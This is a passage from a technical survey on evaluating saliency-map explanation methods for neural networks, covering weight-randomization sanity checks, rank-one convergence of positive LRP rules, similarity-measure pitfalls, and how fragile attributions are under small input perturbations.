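The bracket is the ordinary ReLU condition from the forward pass. The factor max(0, vᵢ) is the extra condition that guided backpropagation applies on the way back, which Nie and colleagues call the backward ReLU. With many filters, the sum divided by N is close to its average, and because v and w are independent, the average is a product of two averages:

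(c / √(2π)) · (c / √(2π)) · y/‖y‖ = (c² / 2π) · y/‖y‖

The forward condition keeps only the filters that have a positive dot product with y. The backward ReLU makes all their coefficients positive, so their components along y add up while their components perpendicular to y cancel. The sum therefore points along y, and putting every patch back in its place gives the image. The result is the same for every class because v contributes only a constant.

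Both conditions are necessary. Removing the backward ReLU gives the plain gradient, where v averages zero, and removing the forward condition gives deconvolution (DeconvNet), where w averages zero. In either case, only noise is left. But most networks of the time also had max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest output in each small window. That output is usually positive, so pooling restores the forward condition, and deconvolution then recovers the image too, though imperfectly.

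The proof also assumes that all patches have the same norm. Patches in an ordinary photograph have different norms, and each is recovered divided by its own norm, so the result is a copy of the photograph with altered contrast. The number of filters required grows with filter size. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

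This is why small local filters matter. In their experiments, a random network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels returned a recognizable picture of a tabby cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units returned noise. Even when the picture was shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, 70,000 hidden units did worse than 64 convolutional filters.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, show that the weight vectors only need to be isotropic (equally likely to point in any direction), not Gaussian. They compared three random versions of VGG-16. Weights drawn from a ring, which is isotropic but not Gaussian, gave maps as close to the input as Gaussian weights did. Weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, which are not isotropic, did clearly worse.

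The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose weights are neither Gaussian nor isotropic. For these, Nie and colleagues offer an argument and some experiments. Trained filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so the map leaves out patches without edges and becomes a partial copy of the image. In the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, the incoming weights of different units have very similar distributions, so the maps for those units should be nearly the same. Mixing these maps in different proportions for different classes would then change the result little. The evidence for similar distributions is thin because the paper shows only two units.

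The experiments are more convincing. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a given layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. They also randomized a single layer in an otherwise trained network. Randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred the map, randomizing a middle one brought back much of the background, and randomizing a late one left the map clean.

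They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same despite the new classification.

### Positive matrices that cancel the later layers

Several versions of LRP, and some related methods, pass back only positive contributions. Their rule, the z⁺-rule, is

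Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · max(0, zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, zₖⱼ)

where zᵢⱼ is again what unit i contributed to the input of unit j. Each layer thus multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. If Z₁ is the matrix for the layer next to the input and Zₙ the one for the last layer, the map is

E(x) = Z₁Z₂ ⋯ Zₙ v

where v selects the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that such products tend towards a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector.

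A two-by-two case shows how fast this happens. Take M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and start with (1, 0) and (0, 1), which could stand for two classes:

| Multiplications by M | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Each multiplication triples the part of a vector that lies along (1, 1) and leaves the part along (1, −1) unchanged. After three steps, the two vectors still differ, but the difference is tiny compared with the part they share. The matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]], which has a negative entry, instead turns every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it by √2, so two vectors at right angles stay at right angles however often we multiply.

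The general proof tracks the angles between the columns of the matrix product. Each new column is a non-negative combination of the old columns, so it lies in their cone, and the widest angle cannot grow. Sixt and colleagues show that this angle shrinks to zero if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. In an actual network, once the product of the lower layers is close to rank one, the later layers can change only the map's scale or sign, and normalizing the map for display removes the scale.

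Fully connected layers satisfy the conditions, but convolutions satisfy them less well because units at distant positions share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal. With 1 × 1 filters, each position converges separately. Overlapping 3 × 3 filters mix neighbouring positions, so the whole map converges, but more slowly. In a simulation that ignored this overlap and used random positive matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, all columns were equal to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

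### Which methods converged

Sixt and colleagues then measured convergence in real networks, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on small images. They kept the weights fixed, replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors, passed both back towards the input and computed the cosine similarity between the two results at each layer. They used five pairs of vectors for each of 200 images.

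Almost every method they tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99:

- LRP with its α-β rule, which weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. With α = 1 and β = 0 this is the z⁺-rule. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 converged too.
- Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, which also use the z⁺-rule.
- PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use estimates of the signal in each layer's input.
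- Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad, a relative of guided backpropagation that passes back only the strongest contributions.

DeepLIFT avoided this convergence, and so did the basic LRP rule (the ε-rule with ε = 0), which is close to gradient times input. LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation or PatternAttribution. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU in the backward pass, which makes it nonlinear, so it is not a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' explanation of that method, and offer only measurements and a partial argument for PatternAttribution.

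DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that negative values prevent convergence. It keeps positive and negative contributions separate but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged.

Sixt and colleagues compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For one image, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

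Using LRP's basic rule in the fully connected layers and its α-β rule in the convolutional layers helps only partly. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the combined maps, but mostly in the brightness of each region, and the fine detail within regions stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination did not prevent convergence. The network's last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 filters mix the whole image.

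A result in *Hidden Monotonicity* fits this account. The paper splits a ReLU network into two parts with non-negative weights and normally applies a correction when it passes gradients back. Without the correction, the strongest pixel of its gradient maps fell on the object in only 40% of images, compared with 46% for random maps. These maps hardly changed when the input changed slightly, and they got the best stability score in the comparison. Convergence to a single direction would produce both the poor localization and the high stability, although rounding errors in the very large numbers involved may have contributed.

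Zheng and colleagues think the rank-one account is too strong. They argue that if the lower layers turned everything into one direction, no change to the upper layers should affect the maps. But when they set most of a network's upper weights to zero instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content. They think maps survive randomization because it leaves enough active units pointing towards the input, which deleting weights does not.

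The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Deleting most of the weights creates the zero and orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes. In convolutional layers, convergence is also partly local, so a region that receives no relevance from the layers above stays blank. The experiment does rule out the strongest reading, that the later layers of these networks cannot affect the map.

### The response from the LRP group

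Researchers who helped invent LRP have replied to this kind of criticism in two papers. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Arras, Osman and Samek object that randomization tests examine a different model from the one in use, so they can mislead. They also find it unsurprising that maps for different classes look alike, because an image classifier computes the same features for every class and only its last layer combines them differently. They prefer to test explanations on computer-generated scenes paired with questions about particular objects, since each question determines which parts of the image matter.

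The objection about altered models does not apply to the comparison between a true and a random class, which used trained networks and unaltered images. The point about shared features is better. It should lead us to expect some similarity between the maps, but it does not justify nearly identical ones, because the last layer decides between the cat and the spaniel, and a map that is the same for both cannot explain that decision.

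In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) respond to proposals to discard methods that fail randomization checks. They covered image regions with blurred copies and recorded how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted these changes substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They conclude that a method can do badly on randomization checks for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

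This is compatible with the mechanisms above. Zheng and colleagues point out that high-scoring pixels in these maps feed many active units, so covering them disrupts the decision. A map built mainly from the lower layers can therefore highlight pixels the network needs without showing why the network chose one class over another.

### Which weights each method misses

The result for guided backpropagation was overstated at least partly because of faulty code. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers.

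| Methods | Mechanism | What new weights do to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP (ε-rule), DeepLIFT | Multiplication by the input | Scores and signs change, but the input stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | Image recovery | Early layers change it; later layers hardly do |
| LRP (α = 1, β = 0), deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | Positive products | Later layers change little beyond scale or sign |
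| Combined LRP rules | Positive products in the convolutional layers | Later layers change the brightness of regions but not their detail |

The table omits the edge effect of convolution because it comes from the network rather than from any one method. The effect can add outlines to any map made by passing signals back through convolutional layers. The table also omits the plain gradient and SmoothGrad because they neither multiply by the input nor filter out negative signals.

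Sarpong and Commey still list failed sanity checks as the typical fault of methods that modify the backpropagation rules, and give guided backpropagation as the example. That description is too coarse for LRP, because some LRP rules respond to the last layer and others barely do. A paper that reports "LRP" without naming the rule could be using either kind.

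## Is randomizing the weights a fair test of an explanation?

Critics of the weight randomization test agree that an explanation should depend on the model it explains. They question whether a method ignores the weights if its map stays similar after randomization, and whether one method is better than another if its map changes more.

### A random network can highlight the right object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail the test. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background, so a faithful map for a trained network should highlight the digit. An untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, since the image contains nothing else. The two maps then look alike even if both are faithful. ImageNet photographs may cause a milder version of this problem, because many show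 a single centred object that matches the label.

Yona and Greenfeld treat this as confounding, where a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its effect. The supposed cause is the choice between a trained and a random network, and the effect is the map. The task influences both, because it determines what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses. Their remedy is to compare the networks over several tasks t:

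Λ(x) = Σₜ (E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. The original test is the special case that includes only standard tasks. A method that responds to training on any of the tasks depends on the model.

They then designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different features from a random one. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. For an intact digit, the guided backpropagation map from this network clearly differed from the map for a random network.

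Another task used images of digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to each. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other.

The ImageNet version used pairs of small photographs. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the pairs to about 77% accuracy. For a pair of espresso and baboon, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso. With a ResNet-18 with random weights, or with the network before fine-tuning, they highlighted both photographs.

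These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, which the correction by Adebayo and colleagues had already weakened. They don't show that it depends on the later layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with fully random ones, and guided backpropagation is known to respond to the early layers. The evidence is also limited to a small set of pictures for two methods, without a similarity score.

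Yona and Greenfeld also suspect that dependence on the model is too weak a requirement to separate the methods people use in practice. Both methods pass their modified test, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Noise gets an excellent score

Binder and colleagues object mainly to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized. They started from the conflict described earlier, in which guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on randomization tests but beat gradient-based methods when the experimenter covers parts of the image.

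The covering experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). For each map, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of the image one after another. If a map highlights the pixels the network's prediction depends on, the class score should fall quickly. They expected this test to agree with weight randomization, because both gradually degrade part of the process, either the image or the network.

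They trace part of the disagreement to the similarity measures. For matching patches of two maps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance cannot be negative, the expected SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

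C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

For maps scaled to between 0 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.04, the bound is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.011. If a different method keeps part of its map after randomization, so that the covariance is 0.02 and the means are equal, its SSIM is 0.0409 / 0.0809, or about 0.51. A procedure that ignores the network and draws new random numbers each time would therefore look far better than this method. Rank correlation and the mean squared difference have the same weakness. Rank correlation, for example, is zero on average for two unrelated maps.

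The same network and image always give the same gradient map. But gradients in deep ReLU networks fluctuate so sharply that they statistically resemble noise, which researchers call gradient shattering. Randomizing the weights therefore changes the whole map, even if it contained little information to begin with.

Binder and colleagues found signs of this in their own results. They scaled the maps so that two unrelated maps with means near zero would have a mean squared difference of about 2. For the gradient and integrated gradients, the difference came close to that value.

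The gradient's low similarity is still evidence that its map depends on the weights. But it does not show how much of the map is information and how much is noise, so it does not justify calling the gradient better than a smoother method.

### Randomization leaves part of the network intact

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely under top-down randomization, because the lower layers keep their trained weights until the last steps. At an intermediate step, the network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the untouched lower part and g is the randomized upper part. If a pixel has no effect on φ(x), it cannot affect the output, whatever the weights in g. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after g is randomized.

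They illustrated this with VGG-16, leaving it unchanged up to layer 12 and trying five sets of random weights above that. In the LRP maps, a lake surface and a lawn stayed unimportant throughout, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball remained visible. A map of what drove the activations at layer 12 already showed much the same pattern.

Regions that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, and every large one is at least K times any small one. The unit's weights are random, from a Gaussian with mean zero. If the large activations together make a positive contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is at most

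½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S / n_L))

For K = 10, this is 3.2% when there are equal numbers of large and small activations, and 9.3% when there are nine times as many small ones. So the strongly activated regions will probably dominate the random unit's output. The theorem covers only one unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on example maps for whole networks.

Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because they have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. Only the smaller part of the map, which ran through the random layer, changed; the rest ran through the skip connection. A completely different map would have been wrong, because the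 network's output had only partly changed.

This experiment is a weaker objection to the usual top-down test, which randomizes the output layer first. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) measured how well VGG-16 and ResNet-18 classified ImageNet photographs during randomization. Randomizing the output layer alone reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

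A network in that state still responds to the fish and not to the lake, but it no longer connects the fish with the right class. A faithful map can therefore stay dark over the lake, but different parts of the image should count for and against the class. Binder and colleagues accept something close to this, since they agree with Sundararajan and Taly that one should compare signed scores. Their argument explains why the two maps would be somewhat similar, but not why they would be almost identical.

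They conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomization affected the map. They also suggest two refinements, comparing only pixels to which the lower layers respond and leaving out the part of the explanation that runs through skip connections. They admit that these are hard to define formally or are limited to particular architectures.

They also acknowledge that covering parts of the image produces unnatural pictures, and that a different replacement for the covered region would give different results. The better occlusion scores of guided backpropagation and LRP therefore don't prove that the ranking from randomization is wrong.

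### Two attempts at repair

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the test. Among other changes, they randomized from the input layer upwards, so that no trained features remain below the random layers. Every method they compared did better in this order. Even the maps from guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺-rule, which had hardly changed under top-down randomization, now changed.

Bottom-up randomization solves one problem, but it cannot detect the fault that top-down randomization revealed in guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation depends on the early layers, so its map changes at the first step. The later steps then cannot show whether randomizing the later layers alone would have changed the map.

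To deal with noise, Hedström and colleagues average each map over N noisy copies of the image before they compare the two networks:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ; θ), (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ; θ̂) )

Here θ stands for the trained weights, θ̂ for the partly random weights, gᵢ for Gaussian noise and ρ for the similarity measure, in this case SSIM. They tried up to 300 copies and used 50, because the results changed little with more.

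As Binder and colleagues would predict, averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse but barely changed the results for guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺-rule. The largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

So noise does favour the gradient, but about nine tenths of the gap remained after averaging. Unless a lot of noise survived, most of the difference between the methods has another cause. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies also turns it into SmoothGrad, so the result no longer describes the map that a user of the plain gradient would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing noise before the comparison can bias the evaluation.

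Their other repair drops the comparison of pixels altogether. It measures how disordered each map is, using the entropy of its histogram:

H(E) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores that fall into the i-th of 100 bins. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing every layer:

q = (H(E(x; θ̂)) − H(E(x; θ))) / H(E(x; θ))

The idea is that a fully random network has a less definite output, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Suppose 90% of the scores in the trained network's map fall into one bin and 10% into another, which gives an entropy of 0.325. If the random network's map spreads its scores evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.386, and the relative increase in entropy is (1.386 − 0.325) / 0.325, or about 3.3. Drawing random numbers for both maps gives a result near zero, because both maps are equally disordered.

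Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods, with random numbers as a control. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a small network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method ranked first in every setting. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of their order in 2018. The random numbers scored lower than they had in the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP with the ε-rule still ranked slightly below them.

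That result raises doubts about the entropy score itself. A histogram does not record where in the image the scores are. If randomization moved every high score from a bird to the sky, the histogram and its entropy would stay the same, and the entropy score would be zero. A method can therefore depend heavily on the weights and still score badly on this test.

Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable results after slight disturbances of the input or the weights, and different results after severe ones. They compared the tests on 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of explanation methods, and in each case one of the new versions scored higher than the original. However, the advantage ranged from only 0.001 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

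### The choice of measure can reverse the verdict

None of this has produced an agreed measure of similarity. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The study tested explanations of a small medical-image classifier, a transformer that divides each image into 196 patches. Angelakis compared the maps for 28 images before and after randomizing all the weights, using several measures, including cosine similarity, which treats the two maps as vectors and is 1 if they point in the same direction.

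| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in patch scores | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

This classifier computes how much evidence each patch provides for a class, and these values are the built-in scores. The two rollout methods trace how information from the patches flows through the transformer's attention layers. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes.

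The built-in map hardly changed as measured by cosine similarity, but the rank correlation between the patch orderings was slightly negative. The overlap of 0.109 is close to the 0.10 that two unrelated rankings would give.

Angelakis attributes the high cosine similarity to the maps being smooth and having no negative values. For example, if four patches have scores of (1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3) for one network and (1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0) for the other, their order is reversed and the rank correlation is −1. But the cosine similarity is 5.24 / 5.34, or about 0.98, because the differences between the scores are small compared with the scores themselves.

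The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. Integrated gradients changes most by cosine similarity but has the second-highest overlap. RISE has the lowest overlap but nearly the highest cosine similarity. Angelakis calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method under all four measures, but the table supports this only for cosine similarity and for the fourth measure, a divergence between the two maps. The study used 28 images, so small differences between methods mean little.

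The right measure depends on how someone will use the map. For a doctor who looks at the brightest patches, the overlap matters and the cosine similarity is misleading.

Some papers now report several measures. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that searches for a set of pixels sufficient for a prediction. On 100 ImageNet images, it compares the method's explanations for a trained network with those for a fully random one. The Pearson correlation, which compares the scores rather than their ranks, was 0.278, the cosine similarity was 0.357, and the selected regions shared only 4.2% of their combined area.

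All three figures indicate a substantial change. But a correlation of 0.278 is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly two otherwise unrelated maps of the same photograph would correlate.

### Comparing random networks with one another

A control can provide that missing figure. Sundararajan and Taly used one in 2018, when they compared random reweightings of the same digit. *GNN-VIEW* includes a similar comparison in its test of a weather-forecasting model.

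The experimenters randomized all the weights five times with different random seeds. They measured how similar the trained model's map was to the random models' maps. They also compared the random models' maps with one another to measure how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture alone. Finally, they compared every map with the input to detect methods that mostly copy it.

When integrated gradients was used to explain a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained model's map was always less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to one another. Training had therefore changed the map more than drawing new random weights would. The maps had almost no spatial resemblance to the input, although variables with large input values tended to get larger total scores. The results were similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 of the model's worst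 ones.

*GNN-VIEW* used the Pearson correlation instead of the rank correlation. Each forecast depends mostly on nearby points, so most scores in a map are almost zero. The experimenters expected these scores to inflate the rank correlation, much as black pixels had on MNIST.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal statistical test that uses random networks for comparison. It argues that a finding about a trained network means little if the same method produces an equally good finding for a random network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

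The test works as follows. The researcher chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits its network, and computes it for the trained network and for B random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one random network does as well as the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

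Instead of randomizing every weight, the researcher can reset one block, use a partly trained network or train on shuffled labels. Each choice tests something different. Resetting only the last block, for example, would test what that block adds.

The paper's experiments test probes rather than attribution maps. Probes are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. In one experiment, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights.

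It is less clear how to apply the test to attribution maps. The paper's suggested statistic is the correlation between a map's scores and the actual effects of changing the features. But a faithful method should have a high correlation on random networks too. For instance, scores computed by covering one patch at a time correlate perfectly with the effects of covering those patches in any network, trained or random. Every random network would then match the trained one, so the p-value would be 1 even though the map is exactly right.

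The test therefore suits claims about what a network has learned, such as "this network relies on the bird's beak", but not the claim that a map is faithful to its network.

### What a failure and a pass each allow

Failing the randomization test is informative if the randomized layers mattered to the output and the two maps are more alike than the shared image and the surviving features can explain. The earlier experiments showed that guided backpropagation's failure meets both conditions for the later layers of convolutional classifiers.

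*Hidden Monotonicity* reports a similar failure for one of its own methods, SplitLRP, which applies LRP to the paper's split network. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, the rank correlation with the original maps was about 1.00. The paper cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and treats the test as only one diagnostic among others. But those objections predict only partial similarity, which is much less than a correlation of about 1.00.

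A user should not rely on either method to find out why a network chose one class over another, although the failure does not rule out other uses.

Moderate similarity between the explanations before and after randomization, such as a correlation of 0.3 or 0.5, allows no conclusion without a control. The result can also depend on which version of the test is used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions that randomize the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from the top down or the bottom up. Guided backpropagation can fail one of these and pass another.

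Passing the randomization test shows only that the map depends on the weights that were randomized. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from all ten methods they tested changed to some extent, so all ten pass if any change counts as a pass. Choosing among them requires evidence about the trained network itself.

*GNN-VIEW* adds evidence of this kind by deleting inputs from the trained weather model, starting with those that integrated gradients ranked highest. This changed the forecasts more than either of two controls, deleting inputs at random and deleting them in order of size. The experimenters never deleted the previous value of the quantity being forecast at the target location, because a skip connection copies it straight to the output and any ranking that put it first would look faithful.

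## How much can a small change in the input alter an explanation?

A map should also not change greatly when nothing relevant has changed. Randomization tests change only the network, so to check this requirement, researchers keep the network fixed and alter the image slightly. The result depends heavily on whether they choose the alteration at random or search for a damaging one.

Let D measure how different two maps are, for instance by the share of their top pixels that they do not have in common. The worst-case change at an image x is

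W(x) = max D(E(x), E(x + δ)), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, where x + δ has the same predicted class as x

Here δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, and ε is the largest change allowed to any one of them. Replacing the maximum with an average over random δ gives the typical effect of noise. A map is fragile if W(x) is large even when ε is too small for a person to notice.

A function of two features shows how the maximum change in an explanation can differ from the average change. Take f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute with a single ReLU as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the output is the same, but the gradient is (0, 1). With ε = 0.01, the worst-case input change moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂. If each feature instead randomly rises or falls by 0.01, only one of the four combinations does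 this.

The gap between worst-case and random changes can be much wider for images. Suppose the total score on the left half of a map rises by c for each unit added to some of the d pixel values, and falls by c for each unit added to the others. If every value changes by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by cdε. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by c√d · ε. A colour image of 227 × 227 pixels has 154,587 values, so the worst case is about 393 times the typical one. Real networks are not this regular, but random noise will seldom come close to the worst case.

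### Noise and worst-case changes on ImageNet

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (posted in 2017, presented at AAAI in 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou measured how much small changes to an image can alter an explanation. They sampled 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional classifier, classified correctly, and computed pixel-importance maps with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They took absolute values and scaled each map to sum to 1, so that only changes in the relative importance of pixels would count.

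In the random condition, every pixel moved up or down by ε. At ε = 8, about 3% of the usual 0–255 range, the maps before and after the change shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels for all three methods. On a 227 × 227 image, 1,000 pixels are about 2% of the total, so two unrelated rankings would share about 2% of their top 1,000. Noise therefore leaves some of the ranking intact but replaces most of the highest-scoring pixels.

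Ghorbani and colleagues then searched for changes within the same limit that would alter the map as much as possible. The predicted class stayed the same in every image and the network's confidence barely changed, but the overlap and the rank correlation fell far below the values for random noise. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it with all three methods.

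The maps from integrated gradients changed least, though they still changed a great deal. Each result is only a lower bound on W(x), because the search may not have found the worst change to the input. Integrated gradients may therefore have a milder worst case, or the search may have worked less well on it.

Maps for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs, changed less than maps for ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of input values, and the calculation above is consistent with that explanation, since √d is only about 55 for CIFAR-10. It is hard to tell how large the difference is, because the CIFAR-10 experiment used another network and compared the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, where two unrelated rankings would share about 10% by chance.

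The same paper found a similar gap between random and searched changes for influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, random noise of size about 10 lowered the average rank correlation between the influence rankings before and after the change to 0.8. A change of size 8 found by search left the rankings essentially uncorrelated, and only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

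### Local detail and overall shape

The damage from random noise looks much smaller when measured by the shift in the map's centre of mass, the average position of its pixels weighted by their scores. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise rearranged small pockets of the map but did not substantially change its overall shape. Of their three measures, the shift in the centre of mass corresponded best to the change that a viewer sees.

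Suppose a row of eight pixels has scores (5, 4, 5, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0). If noise turns these into (4, 5, 4, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0), both of the top two pixels change, but the centre of mass moves by only 0.11 pixels. If the scores instead become (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 4, 5, 4), both of the top two pixels change again, and the centre moves by four pixels. The top-2 overlap with the original is zero in both cases, although a user would probably call the first two maps the same.

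Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that, for this reason, the usual measures exaggerate fragility. They propose counting a top pixel in one map as preserved if it lies close to a top pixel in the other. They added random noise to about 500 ImageNet images and compared a ResNet-50's attribution maps before and after.

| Method | Overlap, same pixels only | Overlap, up to three pixels away |
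|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Integrated gradients does worse than the plain gradient here, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues found the reverse for worst-case changes. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ, but there is no reason to expect the same method to do better in both tests.

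The higher figures in the last column should be compared with the score expected by chance. Allowing three pixels in each direction gives every top pixel a window of 49 positions. If we scatter 1,000 pixels at random over a 227 × 227 image, another random pixel has a 61% chance of landing in at least one of their windows. Two unrelated maps with scattered top pixels would therefore score about 0.61, so 0.79 is much less reassuring than it looks. The chance level is lower for maps whose top pixels form clusters, as they often do.

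Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps of flower photographs before and after a change to the image, which was either random or found by search. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the lenient measure and 30% with the strict one. This only weakly supports the lenient measure, because the 70% includes people who found the two maps different but thought both fitted the image.

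The objection to strict overlap is still a good one, especially for random noise, but it is less clear how much it reduces the worst case. For integrated gradients on MNIST, the changes found by search cut the strict overlap to about 40%, while more than 90% of the top pixels stayed within one pixel of their old positions. But that search targeted the strict measure. When Kamath and colleagues targeted the lenient one, the search did less damage by either measure, which they take as a sign that such a search needs different ideas. Its failure therefore doesn't establish how bad the worst case is under the lenient measure.

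### Making one image's map resemble another's

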